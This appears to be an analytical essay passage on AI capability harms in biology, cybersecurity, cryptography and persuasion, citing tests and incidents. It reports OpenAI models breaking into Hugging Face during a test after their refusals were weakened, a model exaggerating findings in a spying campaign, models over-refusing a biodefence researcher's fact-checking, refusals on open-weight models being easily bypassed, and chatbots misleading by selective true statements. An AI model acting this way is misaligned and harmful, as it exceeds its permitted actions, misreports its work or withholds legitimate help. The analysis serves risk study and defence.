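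Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that Anthropic's systems blocked one request for help writing a grant application. Writing a persuasive application is an ordinary office task. If a model had done it well, an accuracy test would have found no error, and any harm would have come much later, if at all.

McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the users evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. That is suspicious but not conclusive, because a scientist in a country where Claude is unavailable has to evade the restrictions even for harmless work. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Jacob Klein of Anthropic, who said the company did not know whether anyone meant to use the research to make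 a weapon. He still found it concerning that a military institution was doing gain-of-function research.

Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that state actors of concern are linked to significant dual-use research and routinely evade its controls, but not as evidence of imminent biological threats "currently uplifted by Claude". Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who reviewed the findings before publication, went somewhat further and saw them as real-world support for the worry that bad actors are covertly trying to use advanced AI. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate how common such research is.

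Anthropic also uses "uplift" more loosely to mean how much more harm an actor causes with AI than without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. Investigators can estimate this from the actor's conversations, but they have no comparison group that did the same work without Claude.

Anthropic concludes that it will need signals about accounts and institutions to verify that users are legitimate, which is close to the credential checks that Wybitul proposes. For now, companies choose whether to run such checks. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic blocked these users voluntarily and that no legal guardrails exist for such cases.

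Stricter filters can also block legitimate work. Stephen Turner, a data scientist who has worked in biodefence, tried to use AI agents to fact-check his review of biosecurity tests. He writes in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) that nearly every model refused at some point, and he ended up checking the review himself.

### What tests of newer models measure

Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. It has tightened its safeguards because its current models can do more. OpenAI rates its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, "High" for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The ratings appear in the system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model.

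SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also covers outside testing of Astra before its release in November. The testers had several versions of the model, including one without biological safeguards, so they could study capability and refusal separately. On the virology test that Zhang and colleagues also used, Astra scored about 61%, roughly three points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The expert baseline is 21.6%. Astra did worse than earlier models on two other biology tests, and SecureBio describes the changes as mixed, with no distinct step up in capability.

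Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what any safety evaluation measured and which claims that supports. The virology test score supports a claim about knowledge. By 2025 a leading model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the test, but the trial that summer found no significant effect.

Some of OpenAI's tests measure more than knowledge, and Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes several of them. Two experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of Astra without safeguards. They found it weak at this and poor at combining known concepts into anything novel. OpenAI had told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might, so the result may not hold for an expert attacker, who would ask better questions.

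Results from ordinary drug discovery and genomics also suggest that expertise still matters. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked what to do next. The best agents met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's decisions. The agents usually interpreted past experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge to choose better. A user who can supply such hints may therefore get far more from the same model than one who can't, which is a reason to test uplift among trained people as well as novices.

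The system card also describes a test without a human user. In a simulated laboratory, Astra had to design and carry out several weeks of work on harmless organisms, operate the instruments and recover from its own mistakes. If models could do this in real laboratories, a novice's lack of manual skill would matter much less. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for a concerning result on this test.

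## Finding and exploiting software flaws

In cybersecurity, a model can often do the work itself, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to carry out the model's advice by hand and may fail even when the advice is good. A model that can run programs can look for a flaw, try an exploit and see whether it works. Researchers can therefore measure much of what a model could do for an intruder without recruiting volunteers. The same tests show a good deal about what it could do for a hospital's security staff, because much of the work is the same.

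### One search with two uses

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what they shouldn't be able to do, such as read patient records without a password. To find one, a person or a model studies the code, tests how the program behaves and works out where it goes wrong. Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, so a better search method helps both. Even writing an exploit can be part of defence, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and needs urgent repair.

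After the search for flaws, security staff have more to do than an intruder. They need permission to test a system, and they have to fix every serious flaw on every machine that has it. They also have to test each fix and install it without disrupting the hospital's equipment, which can take weeks. An intruder acts without permission, may need only one flaw on one machine, and can use an exploit as soon as it works.

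Suppose a hospital's software has 100 serious flaws. The staff fix 90, and an intruder has a 10% chance of finding each of the other ten. If those chances are independent, the intruder has about a 65% chance of finding at least one. Then a better AI model comes out. If the staff use it to fix 99 of the flaws, and the intruder uses it to raise the chance of finding the last one to 50%, the hospital is a little safer than before. If only the intruder uses it, ten flaws remain, each with a 50% chance of being found, and the intruder's chance of finding at least one rises to 99.9%.

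The assumption of independence probably overstates the intruder's chances, because two people who use the same model will tend to find the same flaws. If staff search first, they may remove most of the flaws the intruder would have found.

Accuracy and reliability help both defenders and intruders, though not always equally. Defenders benefit a great deal from accuracy, because programmers waste time checking flaws that a model reports but that don't exist. An intruder can often test a false lead with little effort and move on. Reliability matters more to the intruder later, when an attack has many steps and one mistake may alert the staff.

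### How long a task models can complete

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cyber capability by the length of the tasks a model can finish without human help. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It calculates each model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

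AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the time horizon of the best models doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. AISI's November 2025 estimate was eight months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten professional security experts and used a 50% success rate, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. A time horizon that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year.

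| Estimate | Kind of task | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cybersecurity | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | Cybersecurity | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's results, analysed by AISI | Software engineering | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

AISI's time horizon measures reliability, because it depends on how often a model succeeds at tasks of each length. A developer could truthfully say that the same progress makes a product more reliable or that it makes the product more dangerous. Progress in ordinary software engineering has had a similar pace, which gives some support to the toy model's assumption that a model's reliability in ordinary work and in harmful work rises together.

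Two models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than the trend predicted. AISI can't say by how much, because its tests have become too easy. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limited how much text the models could process on each task. Without that limit, success rates were too high for it to calculate a time horizon.

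AISI has harder tests called cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. The same version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. These networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to the network. The results therefore show what models can do inside a poorly defended network, but not how well they would do against a well-run security team.

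### How soon everyone has the same models

Developers can keep their strongest models from most attackers by restricting access, but only until open-weight models, which anyone can download, catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models from most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests and models, so the later figure doesn't show that the gap has widened since July.

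Single benchmarks can make the gap look smaller. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, scored higher than two leading American models on a test of finding known flaws but lower than both on a test of developing exploits, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, so this skill can come from deliberate training as well as from general progress. The company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first.

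A model a few months behind can still be much less capable. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a model six to seven months behind can manage tasks only about 35–40% as long as the leader can. This helps explain why CAISI, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, even though it was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it was released.

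Safeguards did little to restrict these models. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI met only occasional refusals from another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, and easily got past them. Price isn't much of a barrier either. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro made less progress.

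### Attacks that used AI

Anthropic has reported several real attacks in which people used its model Claude. In August 2025, it described a campaign of data theft and extortion against at least 17 organisations, some of them in healthcare. That November, it said a group backed by the Chinese state had tried to spy on about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. It estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work.

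Claude also made mistakes during the spying campaign, exaggerating its findings and sometimes reporting login details that didn't work. Anthropic regarded these errors as an obstacle to fully automated attacks. As with the wrong laboratory advice, fixing them would help both honest users and attackers. Like Anthropic's biology cases, these cases have no comparison group, so they don't measure uplift.

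The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was different because no person asked OpenAI's models to do it. Cyber Daily reports that OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks during the test. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent and were trying to solve the problem it had set.

OpenAI (2026) brought in outside experts to review the incident. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's August technical report attributed the incident as much to a failure of alignment as to a failure of security, and traced the behaviour to more than two months before the break-in. OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

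The incident doesn't fit the definition of a capability harm, because OpenAI wanted the models to solve the test but did not want a break-in. It was misalignment, made worse by the models' skill. To learn what the models could do, OpenAI had to weaken their refusals, which removed one safeguard that might have prevented the break-in. Developers who test for dangerous capabilities therefore need to isolate the test strongly and watch for unwanted behaviour in earlier, less serious cases.

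### Project Glasswing and the Firefox results

AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives organisations that maintain important software early access to its strongest models, so they can find and fix flaws before attackers have comparable models. Daybreak is a similar programme.

Some of the clearest results come from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in February 2026, 14 of them serious, and that Mozilla sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Mozilla then got access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

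This is roughly 14 times the previous monthly rate. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase both to the model and to much better techniques for directing models and filtering out false reports. The number of fixes doesn't measure how many attacks Mozilla prevented, since attackers might never have found some of the flaws.

Publishing a fix also reveals the flaw to attackers, which exposes anyone who hasn't installed the fix yet. Working backwards from a fix to an exploit used to take expertise that few people had. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox fixes to Mythos Preview, and it built working exploits for eight of them without help. It also built eight exploits from 21 fixes for Windows, where the source code isn't public.

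A success rate below 50% is enough for an intruder who needs only one exploit. Restricting Mythos Preview doesn't solve this problem, because weaker models can do some of the same work. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. It did this after the fixes became public but before users received the update.

AI can speed up both defenders and attackers and still leave users worse off. Suppose users once installed a fix 30 days after its publication, and attackers took 30 days to build an exploit from it. If AI helps users cut their time to ten days and attackers cut theirs to one, users install the fix three times as fast but are exposed for nine days instead of zero.

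### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography provides the clearest recent example of a dangerous capability that involves no malfunction. Much of the encryption that protects banking, messages and medical records depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. A model that gets better at mathematics may find a fast way to solve them.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026), published in July 2026, reports two such results. Researchers using Mythos Preview found an attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. On November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some lattice-based schemes, a leading type of post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum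 computers. The attack would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists.

Two days later, US security agencies disclosed that AI companies had privately told them about other discoveries, which affected some cryptography in current use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government systems, still urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The mixed messages alarmed people. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply that week, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world is not ending*.

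Anthropic and OpenAI gave more detail in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). Each company had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the mathematics, had always existed, and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies reported them to the government, restricted access to the findings and kept the methods secret. They are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

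In this case the models were right, and they would get full marks on a test of mathematical accuracy. They had not broken a rule, and no attacker had tricked them. Nobody has reported any damage from the findings, so they aren't a capability harm so far. But any harm would depend entirely on the models having done the work well, because a false result would not have threatened anyone's encryption.

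Defenders are also at an unusually large disadvantage here. Mozilla can repair Firefox and send everyone the new version, but a weakness in an encryption method affects every product that uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to replace their vulnerable systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended. US government agencies have until 2035 to finish, with deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. New encryption can't protect data that adversaries have already copied, and the NSA warns that they are collecting encrypted data now to read later.

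### Whether to slow the research

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the US government asked the companies to pause this work. It is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the research and build on it.

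Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, argues for caution in publishing discoveries but against slowing discovery itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supports telling the affected parties first and giving them time to prepare. But people have good reason to trust an encryption method only if experts have tried hard to break it and failed, so less testing would leave them knowing less about which methods are safe. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, so adversaries may still find the same weaknesses if honest researchers slow down.

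Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. Her argument is convincing for the long run. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others with similar models could too, although the companies haven't said whether they found the same ones. The research has already helped defenders, because without it Anthropic and OpenAI might not have brought their own plans forward by years.

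Her argument is weaker for the next year or two, because many organisations are still replacing their encryption and delaying an attacker by even several months could protect some of them. A spy also cannot steal an attack that nobody has worked out. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how far behind the adversaries are and how secure the laboratories are, and outsiders know little about either. The gap of six to seven months in cyber capability is only a rough guide, because Epoch AI did not measure who could find new weaknesses in cryptography.

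### Whether defenders or attackers gain more

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* makes an optimistic case for defence. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker knows about it. Mozilla writes that attackers and defenders had long been roughly evenly matched. Removing every exploitable flaw seemed unrealistic, so companies tried to make exploits too expensive for all but the richest attackers. Mozilla thinks defenders can now win "decisively" with the new models. Insurance Journal reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies similarly wrote of a "defenders' window" in an open letter in August, while predicting that attacks would become more frequent and more complicated. Some of these companies sell the tools they recommend.

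Others stress how quickly attackers are catching up. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes the agencies to believe that nobody can now restrict powerful offensive tools to well-meaning users, and he agrees. Open-weight models also help defenders, since a hospital can run one privately and adapt it to its own needs. But as The Next Web points out, no laboratory can enforce a guardrail once the weights are public.

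Both sides are probably right, but about different defenders. The same model could make browsers much safer and hospitals less safe. Mozilla owns its code, has expert staff and can update most copies of Firefox automatically. A hospital depends on software from many suppliers and may have old scanners that nobody can update without interrupting treatment.

Repeated searches of the same software would be good evidence on the optimistic case. If searches of Firefox with better models turn up fewer and fewer serious flaws, defenders may be using up the supply. The results so far are ambiguous. A search with Opus 4.6 turned up 22 flaws in February, but Mozilla fixed hundreds more in April using a stronger model and better methods. The first search had not found everything, so a search with today's best model may not protect software against next year's. A comparable search with a model newer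 than April's might find very little, but nobody has reported one yet.

It would also help to know how long ordinary organisations take to install fixes, compared with how long attackers take to exploit the flaws. Epoch AI's experiment measured what a model could do before a fix is installed, but not how often criminals do it. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which should show whether models that succeed in undefended networks can also avoid detection.

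The most direct evidence would be defenders' losses. Incident counts won't be conclusive, because victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. A programme such as Glasswing could produce better evidence if it had more applicants than it could help at once. It could offer help to a randomly chosen group of hospitals first and to the rest a year later, then compare the number of break-ins in each group during that year.

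## Persuasion by accurate and inaccurate models

An exploit has to be technically correct to work, but a false argument can persuade people. That makes persuasion the hardest case for the claim that better accuracy does not reduce capability harms. If propagandists need a model to make up evidence, an accuracy test will detect the fabrication, and a more accurate model will be less useful to them.

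How much protection this gives depends on how the model persuades. Suppose a company wants to close a hospital's emergency department and sets up a chatbot to win over the town. The chatbot could do this in three ways:

- It could persuade by evidence, telling residents that patients do better at a larger hospital nearby but that ambulances will take longer to get there.
- It could mislead by selection, describing how well patients do at the larger hospital and never mentioning the ambulances.
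- It could deceive by falsehood, inventing a survey in which most local doctors support the closure.

Few people would object to the fair account. Requiring the chatbot's statements to be accurate would rule out the invented survey, but not the account that omits the ambulances, because everything residents read in that account is true. NIST's definition of "safe" doesn't easily cover the omission either, because a swayed election may not endanger life, health, property or the environment.

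### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, which took place in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. The researchers collected 76,977 responses from adults who rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models, and then rated the statement again. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. A model's effect is the difference in average agreement between the people who talked with it and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

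Training and instructions mattered more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points, while ten times as much computing power adds an estimated 1.6 points or so. Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to moral values were less effective than facts, and giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point.

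Facts don't make every model more persuasive, however. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that the same instruction reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points in US experiments with 19,145 people.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive, and sent only that reply. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o. A propagandist therefore doesn't need a frontier model, or permission from its developer, to be this persuasive.

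The researchers then used language models to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and compared a sample of the ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The language models rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
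|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive draft (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on successful conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Telling Llama-3.1-405B to make up information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |
| Ten times the computing power, same chat training | +1.8 | Higher |

When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. In cases like this, measuring a failure-oriented property such as accuracy would detect part of the harm, because the score would fall as the model became more persuasive.

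Among models with the same chat training, however, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. An evaluator who compared only those models would have given the more persuasive ones higher accuracy scores.

### Whether the false claims do the persuading

The experiments suggest that requiring models to be accurate would not remove most of their persuasive effect. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that false claims added anything once they took the total number of claims into account. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A model pushed to produce many claims may include false ones because it runs short of true ones.

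A rough calculation suggests that an accuracy requirement might reduce persuasion only slightly. In the most persuasive conditions, which had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which about 6.6 (29.7%) were inaccurate. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If every claim, accurate or not, added that much, deleting the inaccurate ones would reduce the effect to about 13.9 points. The 0.3 figure is a correlation, so the true loss could be larger or smaller, and a model might replace the deleted claims with accurate ones.

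*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later tested models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to prepare. The models still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did on UK policy questions. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited a model to human message length and speed, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

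Listeners were poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People can't be relied on to filter out falsehoods during a conversation, so any check on accuracy has to come from whoever builds or runs the model.

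### Conversations about candidates

Changing someone's choice of candidate is harder than changing their view on a policy. Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations moved support by around 2–3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before national elections in Canada and Poland, and another on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where the effects reached double digits.

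Lin and colleagues instructed the models to stick to facts, and most of the claims were accurate. But across countries and models, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai suggest that this reflects imbalances in what the models "know". Chatbots on both sides shifted opposing voters toward their candidate, so an accuracy requirement would restrict campaigns for right-leaning candidates more without stopping either side's.

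### Talking people into and out of conspiracy theories

Political opinions, such as support for a higher minimum wage, have no accepted correct answer, so an evaluator can check only the accuracy of the claims used to persuade people. Conspiracy theories provide a cleaner test because fact-checkers can usually also determine whether the conclusion is true.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with a model could durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether models could also increase that belief. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for or against it. About 91% of the theories were false.

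The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The researchers removed its safeguards in one, used the standard model in another, and told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments in the third.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguing for the theory (points) | Belief after arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
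| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the model was not clearly more persuasive on average when it argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one, although very large changes of mind were more common when it argued against. The instruction cut the effect of promoting conspiracies by roughly two-thirds and left the effect of debunking them about the same. This is the best evidence that accuracy can protect people. The reduction is much larger than the rough estimate for political issues, probably because fewer facts support a false theory than a respectable political position.

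Part of the protection came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o did not argue for the conspiracy theory as instructed. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out accurate information, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard version's effect. A determined propagandist who could get the model to follow the instruction would therefore lose only about a third of its persuasive power.

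### True statements that mislead

The rest of the effect came largely from true statements. A model could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context, or pair two true claims so that they implied a false conclusion. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering", an established term for misleading people with true statements. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third.

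An accuracy test barely distinguishes conversations that promote conspiracy theories from conversations that debunk them. When GPT-4o was instructed to be accurate, its claims scored an average of 85.6 out of 100 in the conversations promoting conspiracy theories and 89.9 in those debunking them, even though the first set left people with more false beliefs and the second with fewer.

An evaluator could instead judge whether a whole conversation moves people closer to the truth. This test would catch paltering about the moon landing, but it would be much harder to apply to the hospital closure, because residents can know all the facts and still disagree about how to weigh better treatment against a longer ambulance journey. The evaluator would have to decide which facts a fair account must include, and campaigners on each side would list different ones.

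A fourth experiment compared newer models, which the researchers explicitly allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually promoted the theories when asked. Of these three, Claude had the smallest share of false claims (41%, compared with 89% for Gemini and 82% for Grok) yet raised belief the most, by 23.2 points. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the other evidence that lying adds little to persuasion.

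GPT-5.2, by contrast, argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote it, and belief fell by 14.0 points. A developer can evidently train a capable model to resist this kind of request. However, the experiment measured what GPT-5.2 tends to do, and didn't test how well it could promote conspiracy theories if someone got past its training.

After a conversation that promoted a theory, the researchers had a model correct the conversation's false claims. In the first experiment, people then believed the theory less than they had before the conversation, though a real propagandist wouldn't supply the correction. Debunking also reduced the proportion of people who would publicly post in support of a theory by 23.9 percentage points, while promotion by Claude or Grok raised it by less than 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant.

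### Persuading people to act

Some persuasion doesn't depend on claims. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used models to encourage 14,779 UK adults to support real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a model made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign with their name and email address.

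The strategies that changed attitudes most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Instructing the model to provide information about the issue worked well on attitudes but had the smallest effect on signatures of the eight strategies, at 16.2 points. A strategy that combined all the others, including emotional appeals and requests for small commitments, had the largest effect, at 23.7 points. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A question such as "Would you like to sign now?" contains no claim to fact-check, so an accuracy test may be an even poorer measure of a model's power to mobilise people than of its power to change their minds.

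Persuasion with fair evidence could also do harm if only a few people can use it. The 2026 study of debaters raises the possibility that influence will go to campaigns with the best models, or to the developers who decide which positions their models argue for. It also raises the opposite possibility, that cheap and skilled advocacy will help small charities compete with richer rivals and leave citizens better informed. Accuracy scores can't distinguish between these outcomes, which depend on who has access to the models.

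### Why elections may be different

All these experiments paid people to take part. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, argue that this leaves out the hardest part of political persuasion, which is getting voters to pay attention. They spent about $200 on advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk with a chatbot about politics, and got 55 conversations. A second campaign offered $1 for taking part, and 73 of the 8,253 people who saw it sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, advertising to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes.

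Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbots cost $48–74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. This comparison assumes that chatbots have the same effect in real life as in a paid survey, while videos keep only 1% of their survey effect. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption favors chatbots. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from 12 experts, whose median was 14%. Using 14% for both methods would reverse the ranking, with videos at about $7 per persuaded voter and chatbots at roughly $340–530. People who choose to talk with a chatbot may pay more attention than people waiting for a video to end, so 14% could be too low for chatbots, but nobody has measured the right figure.

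Models have since become more persuasive. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots and campaign videos were about equally effective once people were exposed to them. In the newer US experiments, models raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The conversations also took more effort than watching a video of a minute or less, and campaigns find it difficult to get that effort from voters.

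The effects also fade, though this matters less if the conversation takes place a few days before the vote. About a third of the effect on candidate preference and 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect on policy views remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The debaters and other human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect.

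Participants in the candidate experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, but it still persuaded them. Chen and colleagues likewise found that a chatbot was about equally persuasive whether it said it was a human or an AI. Suspecting bias may help voters resist persuasion more than knowing that the speaker is an AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased.

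The sceptics' case is strongest against campaigns that have to find an audience for a new chatbot. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that instead used AI to exchange text messages with voters before the US midterm elections in November 2026, mostly to hear from more of them but sometimes to persuade them. No randomised trial from a live election appears to have come out yet, so the effect of these messages on votes is unknown.

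Voters are also starting the conversations themselves. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that some used AI to research their ballots and even to choose candidates. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reports that about half of American adults say they use chatbots, and found that chatbots got facts about voting wrong and recommended candidates. An accuracy requirement would help here, since someone given the wrong registration deadline could lose the chance to vote. It would do much less to stop a developer from instructing its chatbot to favour one candidate using only true statements, and that developer would not have to pay to reach voters.

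## When serving the user harms someone else

Whether a system is trustworthy depends on who is trusting it and what they are trusting it to do. A campaign can rely on a chatbot that wins votes with misleading but true statements, but the voters who talk to that chatbot can't.

Philosophers often treat trust as a three-place relation in which A trusts B to do X. A patient may trust a surgeon to operate but not to invest their savings. Annette Baier's article *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) filled the third place instead with something A values and leaves in B's care, such as a child or a secret. Russell Hardin, in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), argued that B often has a reason to do what A wants because B has an interest in keeping the relationship going.

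Suppose bank robbers trust a getaway driver to wait outside. He waits, drives well and tells nobody, partly because he wants them to hire him again. He is trustworthy to the robbers by Hardin's standard, but pedestrians on his route can't infer anything about their own safety from that, and a more dependable driver may make the robbery more likely. Baier similarly observed that conspiracy and exploitation thrive on trust, as justice does.

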